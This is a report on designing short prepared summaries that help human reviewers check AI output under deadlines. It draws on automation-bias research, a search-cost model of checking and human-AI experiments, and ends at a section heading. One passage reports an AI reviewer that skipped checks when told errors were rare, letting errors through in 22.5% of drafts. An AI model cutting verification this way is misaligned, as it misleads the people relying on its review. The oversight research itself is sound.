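# Designing Short, Prepared Summaries That Help People Check AI Output Under Time Pressure

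## The task of checking AI output against a deadline

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a summary, a diagnosis, a code change or a page of figures. Lawmakers and companies both count on this step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight and how the makers of commercial chatbots tell users to check the answers themselves.

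Checking AI output properly takes a long time. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional work, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt at it. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even an AI that answered instantly and never erred would make this work at most about 3.7 times faster, because an expert would still have to review its output. Many reviewers have only minutes or seconds. One response is to prepare a short aid in advance, so that reviewers read only what they need to make the decision. Such an aid might make reviewers more accurate, or it might only make them faster and more confident.

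### One page, nine figures, three minutes

In an example from Lijo's paper, an AI writes a one-page brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin (operating income divided by revenue) for three companies. The nine figures come from the companies' 10-Qs, the quarterly reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive such a draft for a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes without correcting either error.

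Suppose the reviewer has three minutes, or 20 seconds a figure. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking data-driven articles with AI tools, participants took longer, averaging 33.6 seconds per judgement, and rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7. The claims in those articles were wordier than a revenue figure, so the comparison is rough, but at that pace the reviewer would run out of time during the sixth figure. Whether three minutes is a sensible allowance depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how serious a missed error would be.

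The brief can go wrong in several ways. Lijo planted five kinds of error in drafts like this one:

- a figure from an earlier quarter;
- a year-to-date total in place of the quarter's own figure;
- another company's figure;
- two digits in the wrong order;
- a margin with the wrong numerator, for instance net income where operating income belongs.

Copying another company's figure leaves the same number in the brief twice, which a careful reader might notice. The other errors usually look like ordinary figures, so the reviewer will seldom find them by rereading the page and needs information from outside it.

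### What a review summary is

A review summary is any short aid made for the reviewer, such as a reference sheet, an evidence summary or a checklist.

A reference sheet lists facts to compare the output against. For the brief, it could be a small grid of revenue, operating income and net income for the three companies, copied from the filings. An evidence summary shows where each claim comes from. It places the supporting line of the filing beside each figure in the brief, with the page number and column heading. A checklist directs attention and need not contain any facts. Its items could be questions such as "Does every figure cover three months?" and "Does each margin use operating income?"

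These forms fail in different ways. Someone can prepare a reference sheet before the AI writes its draft, so the sheet need not repeat the draft's mistakes. An evidence summary follows the draft claim by claim, so it omits any fact that the draft leaves out. A checklist takes almost no effort to prepare, but the reviewer must still open the filings to answer its questions, and three minutes may not be enough for that.

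A review summary is precomputed if a person or program prepares it before the review starts, so that preparing it takes none of the reviewer's time. For example, a script could extract the relevant lines overnight. If the reviewer instead had to click a button and wait forty seconds for the same lines, the summary would not be precomputed, because the wait would use more than a fifth of the three minutes.

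A summary is minimal if removing any part of it would change which outputs a reviewer would accept. Its maker can test this by deleting each part and checking whether any decision would change. If the column heading "three months ended June 30" were deleted, a reviewer might accept a six-month figure, so the summary needs that heading. It doesn't need the company's registered address, which affects no decision.

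In related work on fact-checking, *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of sentences that is enough to confirm or refute a claim. One example is the claim that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City. One sentence identifies the band as Forevermore, and another gives Indianapolis as the place it formed. The two refute the claim only when read together, and a third sentence that repeats the band's name just adds reading time. Because a strict selection can omit one of the two necessary sentences and a loose one makes them harder to find, Alt and colleagues rank all the sentences, with the most useful first, and let the reader stop when satisfied.

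A minimal summary can still be useless. For a reviewer who approves everything, a blank page is minimal, because nothing on it would change a decision. A review summary must therefore also be measured by its coverage, the share of the errors in an output that a reviewer could find from the summary alone. A reviewer cannot catch a wrong operating margin from a reference sheet that lists only revenue and net income. If errors are spread evenly across the nine figures, the sheet's coverage is two thirds, however carefully the reviewer reads it.

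### Evidence and verdicts

A review summary can show evidence, a verdict or both. Evidence is source material that the reviewer can inspect directly, such as a quoted passage, a test result or a screenshot. A verdict is a ready-made judgement, such as a green check mark or a confidence score, which the reviewer must either trust or check elsewhere. For a revenue figure in the brief, the summary could show the evidence "Revenue, three months ended June 30: 1,300" or the verdict "Revenue: verified".

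*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. In the paper's example, a person told only that a maze has a route from entrance to exit must solve the maze or trust the AI, but if the AI also draws the route, they can trace it in moments. Some hard problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take exponential time but checking one is quick.

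Fok and Weld then sorted 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team clearly failed to do so. In the remaining three, the team succeeded, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, and five cases are few, so the pattern supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

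Evidence has limits too. In the maze, a route that runs through a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong, but another route may exist. In the brief, a quoted line that disagrees with a figure exposes a problem, but a line that agrees may be the wrong line. For example, a six-month total in the brief will match the six-month total in the filing even if the brief should have given a figure for a different period. The evidence should therefore include the column heading, which shows the period.

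People can mistake an account of how the AI reached its answer for evidence about the case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Both conclusions came from the same model, and the experimenters arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the conclusions agreed, showing them reduced the share of AI errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. People could make the same mistake with a reference sheet filled in by the model that wrote the brief, since the two can match because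 they share an error.

People appear to want evidence. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants, by their own account, used the evidence 67.8% of the time, the AI's verdict about 41% and its stated certainty 31%. Some found evidence more credible because it contained statistics, although nobody had told them where the statistics came from. Readers could easily give a sheet of figures the same unearned trust.

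### Four outcomes of a review

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu show the four combinations in a two-by-two table in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*. Accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one are successes. Accepting a wrong output is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false rejection. Correcting a wrong draft counts here as rejecting it.

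False acceptance is distinct from escaped errors and overreliance. An escaped error is one that remains after review. For example, if a reviewer fixes one of two wrong figures and approves the brief, the other figure is an escaped error. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output that the reviewer could have caught by checking. Passi and colleagues use the term for any acceptance of wrong output, but the narrower sense is more useful for judging an aid, because a reviewer with three minutes cannot catch an error that takes an hour to find.

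Overall accuracy combines the four outcomes into one number, which is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 briefs contain an error. A reviewer who accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong briefs and mistakenly refuses 6% of the right ones is only 93.3% accurate.

| | Accepts everything | Checks imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Right briefs accepted | 950 | 893 |
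| Right briefs refused (false rejection) | 0 | 57 |
| Wrong briefs refused | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong briefs accepted (false acceptance) | 50 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy on right briefs | 100% | 94% |
| Accuracy on wrong briefs | 0% | 80% |

A reviewer who accepts every output without checking can score higher on accuracy than one who checks. If *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of right outputs accepted and *d* the share of wrong outputs refused, then accuracy is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qd*. When *q* is 5%, accepting everything gives 95% accuracy. Catching every wrong output adds only five points, and refusing about 5% of the right outputs cancels that gain.

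It also matters whether the 5% error rate applies to each figure or to each brief. If each of the nine figures in a brief has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%. A person who approves everything would then be right about 95% of the figures but only 63% of the briefs.

In the car-price experiment, people who saw both separate conclusions with explanations were more accurate overall than people who saw only the combined advice (66.9% against 61.8%), but they were also more willing to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues could not establish a difference in overriding across all four groups, but pooling the groups by whether they saw the separate conclusions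 showed a significant fall, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Accepting all the advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

Many studies cannot be read this way. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these decisions, accuracy is the most widely used measure, and it does not show how people responded to right and wrong advice separately.

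### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, the limited store in which a person holds and compares things at one time. The idea comes from John Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), which was about learning. Students often solve problems by comparing their current position with the goal and looking for a step that narrows the gap. Sweller argued that this search takes up so much capacity that little remains for learning the general pattern behind the problem.

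People can hold only a few items in short-term memory. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts the well-known estimates by George Miller, of about seven items, and Nelson Cowan, of about four meaningful groups of items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work in which recall falls to about three groups when experimenters stop people from silently repeating what they have to remember.

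Nine figures exceed all of these estimates, and the reviewer has to remember more than the number for each one. To check a figure against a filing, the reviewer must keep its value, company, measure and period in mind while finding the right row and column, then compare the two numbers. Checking a margin also requires a division. With operating income of 182 and revenue of 1,300, the margin is 14.0%, but mistakenly using net income of 130 gives 10.0%, which is equally believable. If the summary places the brief's number directly beside the filing's number, the reviewer no longer has to remember the details or search for the match. The reviewer still has to judge whether the two numbers describe the same thing, and the summary cannot make that judgement without becoming a verdict.

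### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s, studied it in simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, separates two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite indications that it is wrong.

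In one experiment, 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka's team told them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid were 65% accurate, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

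A reviewer of the brief can make both mistakes. If a sheet flags two doubtful figures, the reviewer may skip the other seven. The reviewer may also trust a green check mark beside a wrong figure over the line from the filing printed next to it. In Skitka's second experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify". Telling people explicitly about the two kinds of error lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors.

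*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, found that people pay less attention to what automation is doing when several tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The problem may therefore extend beyond students in a simulator to professionals with their names on a document.

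### When the output is hours of work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The full record of those steps is its trace. Agents make checking harder because the reviewer has more material to check in the same amount of time. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one research run with 554 tool calls by the main agent, 79 deployments of subordinate agents and almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The subordinate agents produced 89% of those tokens.

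The tasks are also getting longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Agents usually finish much faster than the expert would, so work that would take a person two days can reach a reviewer the same afternoon. Requests for permission along the way offer limited protection, because people who face many of them stop reading closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

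A long trace does not always need a long summary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workings. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise result can also hide the moment the decisive action took place. "Account renamed and message sent" would be true of that run, and a reviewer could approve it in two seconds. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need the names of the actual and intended recipients.

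## Theory: how long checking should take and what a summary changes

How long a reviewer should spend on the nine figures depends on how often drafts are wrong, how much harm a missed error does, how quickly the reviewer finds an error, and how long a repair takes. Lijo combines these four quantities in a model of checking. Its mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman, who worked for the US Navy in the 1940s on how to search for targets.

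### How long checking pays

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the reviewer has no idea where it might be. The chance of finding it is then the same in every minute of looking. The chance of having found it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 45% of errors within three minutes and 63% within five. Each further minute brings less, because fewer errors remain.

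An error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An escaped error costs *c* minutes later, often of someone else's time. The expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is therefore

*V* + *q*[(1 − exp(−*V*/κ))*R* + exp(−*V*/κ)*c*].

One more minute of checking costs a minute. In return it finds errors at the rate (*q*/κ)exp(−*V*/κ), and each one found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should continue as long as the saving is larger than the cost. At the very start the saving per minute is *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ, which exceeds one minute only if *q* is above

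*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

Below that error rate, checking does not pay at all. Above it, the saving shrinks until it equals the cost, and the best time to stop is

*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

Lijo illustrates the model with κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so that an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold *q*† is then 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should check for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes. Three minutes is therefore much too short. It would be right if only 1.5% of drafts were wrong, or if an escaped error took about 101 minutes to undo instead of 600.

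The reviewer and the employer may see the loss from an escaped error differently. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a related model of how much work to hand to an AI and how hard to check it, in which the worker and the institution have separate losses from a failure. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who feels only 101 of the 600 minutes lost to an escaped error will stop checking after three minutes and let an error through in 5.5% of drafts, while the company would want 12.3 minutes of checking.

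A reviewer who stops checking at the best time lets errors through in a share *q*† of drafts, whatever the AI's error rate *q*. A better AI therefore shortens checking but does not make the approved drafts more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked. If the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but errors would still escape in 0.85% of drafts. Making errors easier to find lowers *q*†, so it does make the approved drafts more accurate.

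### What a review summary changes

In this model, a review summary works by lowering κ. The table shows the effect of a summary that halves κ to 2.5 minutes, when 10% of drafts are wrong and everything else stays the same.

| | κ = 5 | κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below which checking does not pay | 0.85% | 0.42% |
| Best checking time | 12.3 min | 7.9 min |
| Drafts with an escaped error, at the best time | 0.85% | 0.42% |
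| Expected total cost, at the best time | 18.3 min | 11.4 min |
| Errors found in three minutes | 45% | 70% |
| Drafts with an escaped error, after three minutes | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Expected total cost, after three minutes | 36.4 min | 21.8 min |

The summary makes an unhurried reviewer faster and more accurate. Its total benefit is 6.9 minutes a draft, so it is worth preparing only if preparation takes less time than that. For a reviewer with a three-minute limit, the benefit rises to 14.6 minutes, all of it from catching more errors, so a deadline justifies more preparation.

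A summary can lengthen the review when errors are only slightly more common than *q*†, because faster checking makes it worth checking for longer. At an error rate of 1%, halving κ raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes. A manager who judged the summary only by review time would count that as a failure, even though the share of drafts with an escaped error had halved.

### The cost of leaving something out

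So far we have assumed that the summary covers every possible error, but a short sheet usually won't. For example, a sheet might halve κ from 5 to 2.5 minutes but let the reviewer find only 86% of errors, however long they look. These numbers are invented, and the coverage of a real sheet would need measuring. In *V* minutes, a reviewer using this sheet would find 0.86 × (1 − exp(−*V*/2.5)) of all errors, while one reading everything would find 1 − exp(−*V*/5).

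| Minutes | Sheet only | Reading everything | Sheet first, then the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 6 | 78% | 70% | 79% |
| 9 | 84% | 83% | 89% |
| 12 | 85% | 91% | 94% |

At three minutes, the sheet is clearly better. The two methods perform equally well at about nine minutes. After that, reading everything finds more, because the sheet can never exceed 86%.

The last column shows a reviewer who uses the sheet for up to about four and a half minutes and then turns to the sources. By that point, an unnoticed error is as likely to lie outside the sheet as on it, so the sheet has lost its advantage. This calculation treats the two searches as independent, but a reviewer who finds no errors on the sheet and becomes convinced that the brief is right will search the sources less carefully.

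The crossing point comes earlier when coverage is lower. If a sheet halves κ and covers a share *C* of the errors, the two methods perform equally well at κ ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) minutes, where κ is the value without the sheet. The sheet without operating income, which covered two thirds of the errors in the brief, would stay ahead for only about three and a half minutes. A sheet that covered half the errors or fewer would never be ahead.

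### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm or makes a faulty repair. It also assumes that the chance of finding the error is the same in each minute of checking, and that the reviewer knows the true error rate and decides in advance how long to check.

A brief can contain two wrong figures, and finding one is a good reason to look for another. Reviewers who stop at the first error they find also need a slightly different rule. In that case, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer constant. Lijo calculates that it is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more errors would escape as the AI improved.

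The exponential curve assumes a constant chance of finding an error, which suits a reviewer who searches at random, but a methodical reviewer eventually runs out of figures to check. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review briefs like the one with nine figures, looking up one line of a filing at a time. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first part of that pattern fits the exponential curve, but a reviewer who can check everything has no reason to let 0.85% of drafts through with errors. The logarithmic rule for checking time also failed when Lijo tried detection curves in which the chance of finding the error rises or falls over time.

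The most important assumption for judging a summary is that reviewers know the true error rate. Suppose that 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. With κ at 5 minutes, the reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Measured checking time falls by nearly 12 minutes, but the expected total cost rises by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would raise the expected total cost by only about 7 minutes, so it does much less harm than underestimating it tenfold.

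Lijo's AI reviewer made the same trade-off. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes. When told the true error rate of 30%, it checked something in all 40 drafts and missed no errors. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts and let an error through in 22.5% of all 40. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo did not test people, who may respond differently.

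A summary can create this problem by looking reassuring. In the example with κ halved to 2.5, the summary's whole benefit disappears if it also makes the reviewer underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 5.5. That overconfident reviewer would finish in 3.6 minutes and let errors through in 2.3% of drafts, while a well-informed reviewer without the summary would take 12.3 minutes and let errors through in 0.85%. The expected total cost is the same for both.

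The true error rate is also hard to learn. An auditor would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Reviewers must also judge their own skill. In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that among people of equal ability, AI assistance helped those who judged their own ability accurately more than those who did not.

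### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

The model describes what a reviewer should do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people actually make this kind of choice, weighing the effort and reward of engaging with a task against those of accepting the AI's answer. If so, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

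Five studies with 731 online participants tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, its path always passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

Drawing the path reduced overreliance in hard mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in easy mazes of 10 by 10, presumably because people could solve those themselves. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help at any difficulty, since participants had to translate each word into a move. For the same reason, a review summary that prints the relevant lines could help where one that only lists page numbers would not.

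In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the search model, the drawn path lowers κ, and the higher payment raises the part of *c* that the reviewer feels.

The researchers had predicted that the path would also reduce overreliance in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, but it didn't. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but a theory that can explain a missing effect by saying the task took too much or too little effort is difficult to refute unless someone measures the effort separately.

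The fifth study came close to doing so by letting participants choose between a 100-credit reward with only the suggestion shown and a smaller reward with the path shown too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, even though the path had not reduced overreliance in medium mazes. They may have been paying to save effort, in which case a reviewer's enthusiasm for a summary is poor evidence that it prevents errors.

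Another objection is that participants may not have known enough to make the best decision. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), which presents work with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, argues that researchers can blame a loss of performance on bias only if participants had the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, although participants got some idea from five or ten practice mazes with feedback, depending on the group. Their studies can show that overreliance responds to effort and rewards, but not how much of it a fully informed person would have avoided.

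The experiments also gave the explanations ideal conditions. The error was visible in every wrong path, the stakes were small and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. A summary written by AI, however, can leave out the line that matters or quote the wrong one. The blue path is an especially favourable case, because a program that can detect when a path crosses a wall can already identify the answer as wrong.

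### What makes an answer easy to verify

The maze results support Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help decisions to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Fok and Weld treat this as a matter of degree, so a path that covers 90% of the way to the exit might still save enough work to be useful. But a complete path can be useless if the question changes. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest. A path to that exit shows that it can be reached, but a person would need the shortest path to each exit to confirm that it is the nearest. Likewise, if a brief claims that one of three companies has the highest operating margin, the summary must also show the other two companies' margins.

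The type of evidence also doesn't determine whether it can confirm an answer. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia can confirm where Albert Einstein was born because it contains the whole answer. Highlighted words in a film review can't confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and then call the film terrible.

When the AI's reasoning doesn't allow this kind of check, showing it can mislead people in two ways. They may accept a wrong answer because the reasoning is plausible, or reject a right answer because the reasoning is faulty. Even someone who realizes that faulty reasoning doesn't make the answer wrong must still solve the problem from the beginning, and so saves no time.

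An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the AI really reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. For example, a line from a filing confirms a revenue figure whether or not the AI read that line. They are replying to the objection that an explanation should above all be faithful, since one made up afterwards seems deceptive. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time where an AI goes wrong, which a reviewer who sees hundreds of briefs might need.

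Many decisions have no answer to verify, which is a harder limit. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a summary of the case can't change that. Verification also depends on the reviewer's knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that operating margin uses operating income will accept a margin calculated from net income, even when both figures are in view.

Fok and Weld also question the usual practice of judging reviewers by outcomes alone, and prefer to ask whether following the AI was the better strategy given what the reviewer could have known. If a reviewer is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI when in doubt seems sensible. Yet a study that measures only outcomes would record overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Likewise, in the search model, a reviewer who stops checking at the best time still approves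 some wrong drafts, and those false acceptances do not show that the reviewer should have checked for longer.

### What "minimal" can mean exactly

An exact test of what to leave out helps limit a summary to what the reviewer needs. Statisticians have such a test in the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. For example, someone who wants to know whether a coin is fair needs the number of heads in ten tosses but not their order.

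Write θ for the unknown quantity, *X* for the full data and *T*(*X*) for the summary. The summary is sufficient if

P(θ | *X*) = P(θ | *T*(*X*))

whatever the reader believed beforehand. In words, a person who reads the summary ends up with the same beliefs about θ as a person who reads everything. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, which means that nothing more can go without losing information about θ.

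For the brief, θ is the set of correct figures. The three filings may run to hundreds of pages, but nine numbers are enough: revenue, net income and operating income for each company, with the period each number covers. The reviewer can calculate the margins from them and, if the numbers are certain to be right, needs nothing else from the filings.

A reviewer who only accepts or rejects needs even less information. Suppose that rejecting a draft adds 30 minutes of work and accepting a wrong one adds 600. The reviewer should then reject whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5%. Drafts with a 1% and a 3% chance of error should both be accepted, so the summary need not distinguish them. A minimal review summary keeps only the distinctions that affect the decision, so it can be shorter than a statistically sufficient one. What it must include depends on the decision. For example, a reviewer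 who must correct the draft needs to know which figure is wrong and what should replace it.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning reduces the summary to a one-word verdict, "accept" or "reject". That would be enough if whoever prepared it were never wrong. Because preparers can be wrong, reviewers sometimes have to overrule them, so even a minimal summary should include evidence that helps the reviewer decide whether to believe the verdict.

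### Why an ideal reviewer needs no summary

In work published in the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the truth, so every summary is a garbling of its sources. Blackwell proved that an ideal decision-maker never does worse on average with the original than with the garbled version, whatever the decision or the stakes.

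One half of the proof shows that having the original cannot leave a person worse off than having only the garbled version, because they can produce the garbled version themselves and then do exactly what they would have done with that alone. The other half shows that if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second source must be a garbled version of the first.

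By this result, a summary can at best be as useful as its sources, and it matches them for every decision only if it is sufficient. The result assumes an ideal decision-maker who reads instantly and without effort, and draws the right conclusion from everything. Summaries are useful only because reviewers differ from that ideal. The invented sheet with 86% coverage contains less information than the filings, but a reviewer using it finds more errors in three minutes because the filings take longer to read.

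Limited attention can make extra information harmful even without a deadline. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model an adviser who wants a person to decide well, while the person also wants to limit the effort of thinking. If the decision depends on a single issue, the adviser should always reveal everything. With several issues, the person may spend their effort on the wrong one, and the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding information about that issue.

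Their follow-up paper, *Optimal Attention Management*, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for a test. The answer to each question is true, false or uncertain, and the student earns more marks the closer the response is to the correct answer. If attention takes little enough effort, the teacher should tell the student everything. If it takes somewhat more effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. If it takes more still, the teacher should present some uncertain answers as leaning one way. These distortions give the student fewer distinctions to learn and make the remaining ones worth the effort.

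The result is a reason not to show everything, but it gives little practical guidance for designing a review sheet. The adviser must know how much effort it takes the student to pay attention, and the model assumes that ignoring information takes none. A reviewer looking for one line among forty does have to put effort into getting past the other thirty-nine. The single-issue result therefore doesn't show that a long sheet is harmless when the only question is whether to accept a draft.

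*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment in which withholding detail helped professional loan specialists. The 150 specialists had to approve the loans they expected borrowers to repay. Some saw an AI's risk score as a percentage, and others saw only whether it was above or below a threshold. With a 50% threshold, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Specialists did worse with thresholds of 30% and 70%, which the theory had not recommended.

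The simpler signal helped because the specialists misused the exact score. Some made the worse choice when they saw a score of 55%, and grouping that score with scores of 80% or 90% pushed them towards the better one. But the applications gave the specialists no useful information beyond what the AI already had, so they did best when they followed the AI. A signal that encourages agreement could do harm when the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

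### Which AI judgements to show people

A larger experiment tested how much detail to show when people can find information that the AI lacks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probability that each statement was true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. In this report's terms, this was a verdict without evidence. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement.

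The economists use "sufficient statistic" to mean a curve showing how often people judge correctly after the AI reports a given probability, which differs from Fisher's classical sense. If people's accuracy depends only on the reported probability, a designer can use this curve to predict how well any way of sharing the AI's judgements would work, without testing each one.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's exact probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

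The shape of the curve also shows how much detail to reveal. Merging two AI probabilities into their average doesn't change people's average accuracy where the curve is straight, but lowers it where the curve bends upwards. The measured curve bent upwards overall but was close to three straight pieces, so three signals should have worked nearly as well as exact probabilities.

The second stage tested that prediction and several others. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

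| What participants learned about a statement | Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | Participants | 68.9% |
| The AI's exact probability | Participants | 72.3% |
| One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | Participants | 72.5% |
| No separate AI probability | The AI if confident, otherwise participants | 74.7% |
| The AI's exact probability | The AI if confident, otherwise participants | 74.9% |

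The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 percentage points of these results. Replacing exact probabilities with three signals did no measurable harm. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about helped more than any refinement of what participants saw. On the remaining cases, showing the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

People who saw no AI judgement did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the number people see, which this result shows is not exactly true.

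Participants also spent less time and searched less often when they saw the AI's probability than when they saw no AI judgement, by 9% to 11% depending on the measure. This drop in effort was largest when the AI was confident, but it had little effect on how much useful information they found. Their main mistake was trusting their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The economists estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' tendency to give the AI too little weight would add 0.1.

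Agarwal and colleagues used the 2024 curve to estimate what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly alone. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, with a predicted accuracy of 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model as they did to GPT-4o. They also depend on imperfect labels. In a sample of 20 cases where the newer model disagreed with the database, the economists attributed 12 of the disagreements to wrong or ambiguous labels.

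## Experiments on time limits, effort and rare errors

In the search model, a deadline only ends the checking early. Real reviewers may also check differently because their time is limited. Several experiments have tested this by setting time limits for people judging a mix of right and wrong AI answers.

### Logic puzzles with a 60-second timer

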